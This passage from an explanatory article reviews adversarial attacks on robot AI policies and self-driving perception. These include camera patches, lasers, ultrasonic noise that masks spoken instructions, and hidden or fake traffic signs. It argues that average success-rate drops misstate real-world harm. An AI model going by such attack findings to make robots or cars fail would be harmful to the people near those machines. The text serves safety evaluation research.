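*Success averaged over the four LIBERO suites and six camera attacks, calculated from Lu and colleagues.*

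For the camera attacks, the results in simulation did not match those on the physical arm, although the paper describes a "strong alignment" between simulation and reality. Even the strong simulated attacks lowered π0-FAST's average success by only ten points, while on the physical arm π0-FAST failed all 60 attacked trials. The real interference may have been stronger than the simulated version. The policies may also have been easier to disturb after training on only an hour of data from the physical arm.

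The simulated average also hides large differences between suites. Under the strong laser attack, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 87.8% of rollouts on Spatial but only 5.6% on Object.

The simulated and physical results agreed much better for the microphone attacks. When ultrasonic noise drowned out the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 62% of simulated rollouts and seven of ten physical trials, while π0-FAST succeeded in 38% and three of ten. This makes sense because speech-recognition software turns the sound into text, so the policy receives much the same input in both settings.

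So no single correction converts a simulated performance drop into a physical one. Lu and colleagues saw the physical arm drop objects, hit its surroundings, grasp the wrong object and move erratically, but they don't report how often each occurred. Wang, Liu and colleagues also describe dangerous movements without counting them. All three studies show that attacks can disable physical robots, but none reports how likely harm is.

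### From the policy to the whole system

A working robot has safeguards besides its policy, such as limits on speed and force, zones that it may not enter, emergency stops and a human supervisor. If a safeguard turns a dangerous movement into a harmless stop, the task still fails and the drop stays the same. The chance of harm is

P(dangerous movement | attack) × P(safeguards fail | dangerous movement and attack).

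If a contact sensor stops robot B before it does damage in 99% of its collisions, the rate of harmful collisions under attack falls from 5 in 100 rollouts to 1 in 2,000. A patch in the camera's view shouldn't affect a contact sensor, but it could defeat a safeguard that uses the policy's camera to detect people.

A supervisor needs time to react. An arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels 12.5 centimetres in the half-second someone might take to press a button. This may be acceptable over an empty table but not with a needle in a patient. Jin and colleagues imagine a surgeon who watches the operation on video, but they didn't measure how quickly surgeons would notice an attack. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example when a car halts on a motorway.

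Speed limits and contact sensors also can't detect a harmful task that a redirected robot carries out smoothly.

Researchers have studied the gap between component and system more closely in driving. *SoK* (2022), a survey of AI security in autonomous driving, distinguishes component-level evaluation, which tests one part such as an object detector, from system-level evaluation, which tests how the whole vehicle drives.

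Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured both detection failures and traffic violations caused by stickers and altered posters that hide stop signs from detectors. They filmed the signs on a real road and recorded how often four detectors recognised them at each distance. They then gave a simulated car the same detection rates and let it track the sign, plan and brake. The most effective attack had a success rate of 71.2% against the detector, but the car didn't run the stop sign in any test at 25, 30 or 35 miles an hour. Each attack was tested only ten times at each speed, so by the rule of three, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 10% (the 95% upper bound for 30 runs without a violation).

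The 71.2% also overstates the attack's effect on the detector. It is the average miss rate over nine distance ranges, from 4 to 45 metres, and the detector never recognised even the unaltered sign from beyond 20 metres. The miss rate for the unaltered sign, calculated the same way, is 66.4%, so the attack added less than five percentage points.

Another attack made a different detector miss the sign 53.1% of the time, but mostly at distances where missing it didn't matter. At 30 miles an hour the car needs about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres away, the detector still recognised the sign in 90.4% of frames, and the tracking software then retained it.

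These safeguards don't stop every attack. When the researchers designed a new attack that accounted for the car's braking distance and the rest of its system, violations rose by around 70%. An attack can therefore leave a whole system unharmed because it wasn't designed for that system, just as an attack on a policy can cause only a small drop because it is weak.

Commercial cars show a similar gap. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested attacks that hide signs from four car models, in 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. Only two combinations worked (6.7%), while the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6%. But some of the attacks that worked did so every time, so the low average does not mean that an affected car is safe.

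The researchers found that these cars often remember a sign until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed every time the car could detect it, while an attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once. If the car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides it 90% of the time on each chance succeeds overall in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of cases. A false sign that fools the detector 10% of the time on each chance succeeds overall in 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of cases. Success rates measured on the detector alone therefore can't show which attack is more dangerous.

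*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found a lack of research on why some attacks on components don't become system failures. Recent driving studies do use measures that are closer to harm:

- *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports collisions and departures from the road separately from stalls and timeouts. Route completion alone would combine them, as success rate does for robots A and B.
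- In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), false data about another vehicle's position delayed a simulated car's braking in four of ten cases. The estimated time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5.
- *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) counts a collision as attack-associated if either vehicle was following a command based on attacked data when it happened. It also compares the total number of collisions with the number in an unattacked run.

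An attack can also replace one kind of failure with another. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which tested altered text inputs to driving models, found that this sometimes happened when an already unstable car was pushed off its path. The total number of failures might not change if, for example, a car that would have left the road hit another vehicle instead.

### The case for average drops

Average drops are still useful because they are easy to measure. A simulator can score hundreds of rollouts without anyone watching, and failures under a strong attack are common enough to study in small samples. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting that a defence has halved a failure rate, at the usual 5% significance level. This takes about 40 rollouts with the defence and 40 without if the rate falls from 60% to 30%, but more than 15,000 of each for a collision rate that falls from 0.3% to 0.15%.

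Measured drops in performance let research teams compare results when they use the same tasks, attack and budget. Xu and colleagues, for example, were able to show that retraining made OpenVLA more resistant to their patch. A safety test designed around one factory's layout and safeguards would be more relevant to that factory, but its results would be harder to compare with those of other tests.

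Safety figures also need to be read alongside task success. Li and colleagues call success rate "not a safety metric per se", but recommend it as a counterbalance because a robot that refused every task would cause no violations but be useless.

An average drop in performance can rank policies correctly for safety if the failures that adversarial inputs add are, on average, about equally harmful for each policy. This is more plausible for two versions of one policy on the same arm than for different robots in different places. Even for two versions of one policy, the assumption can be wrong, because a defence that keeps the robot moving when it would otherwise have stopped might reduce failures but increase collisions.

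Researchers can estimate how many of the added failures are dangerous by watching a sample of them. If the success rate drops 30 points and a tenth of the added failures are dangerous, the attack causes about three dangerous failures per 100 rollouts. That estimate leaves out any harm in rollouts that succeed, so the sample should include some of those too.
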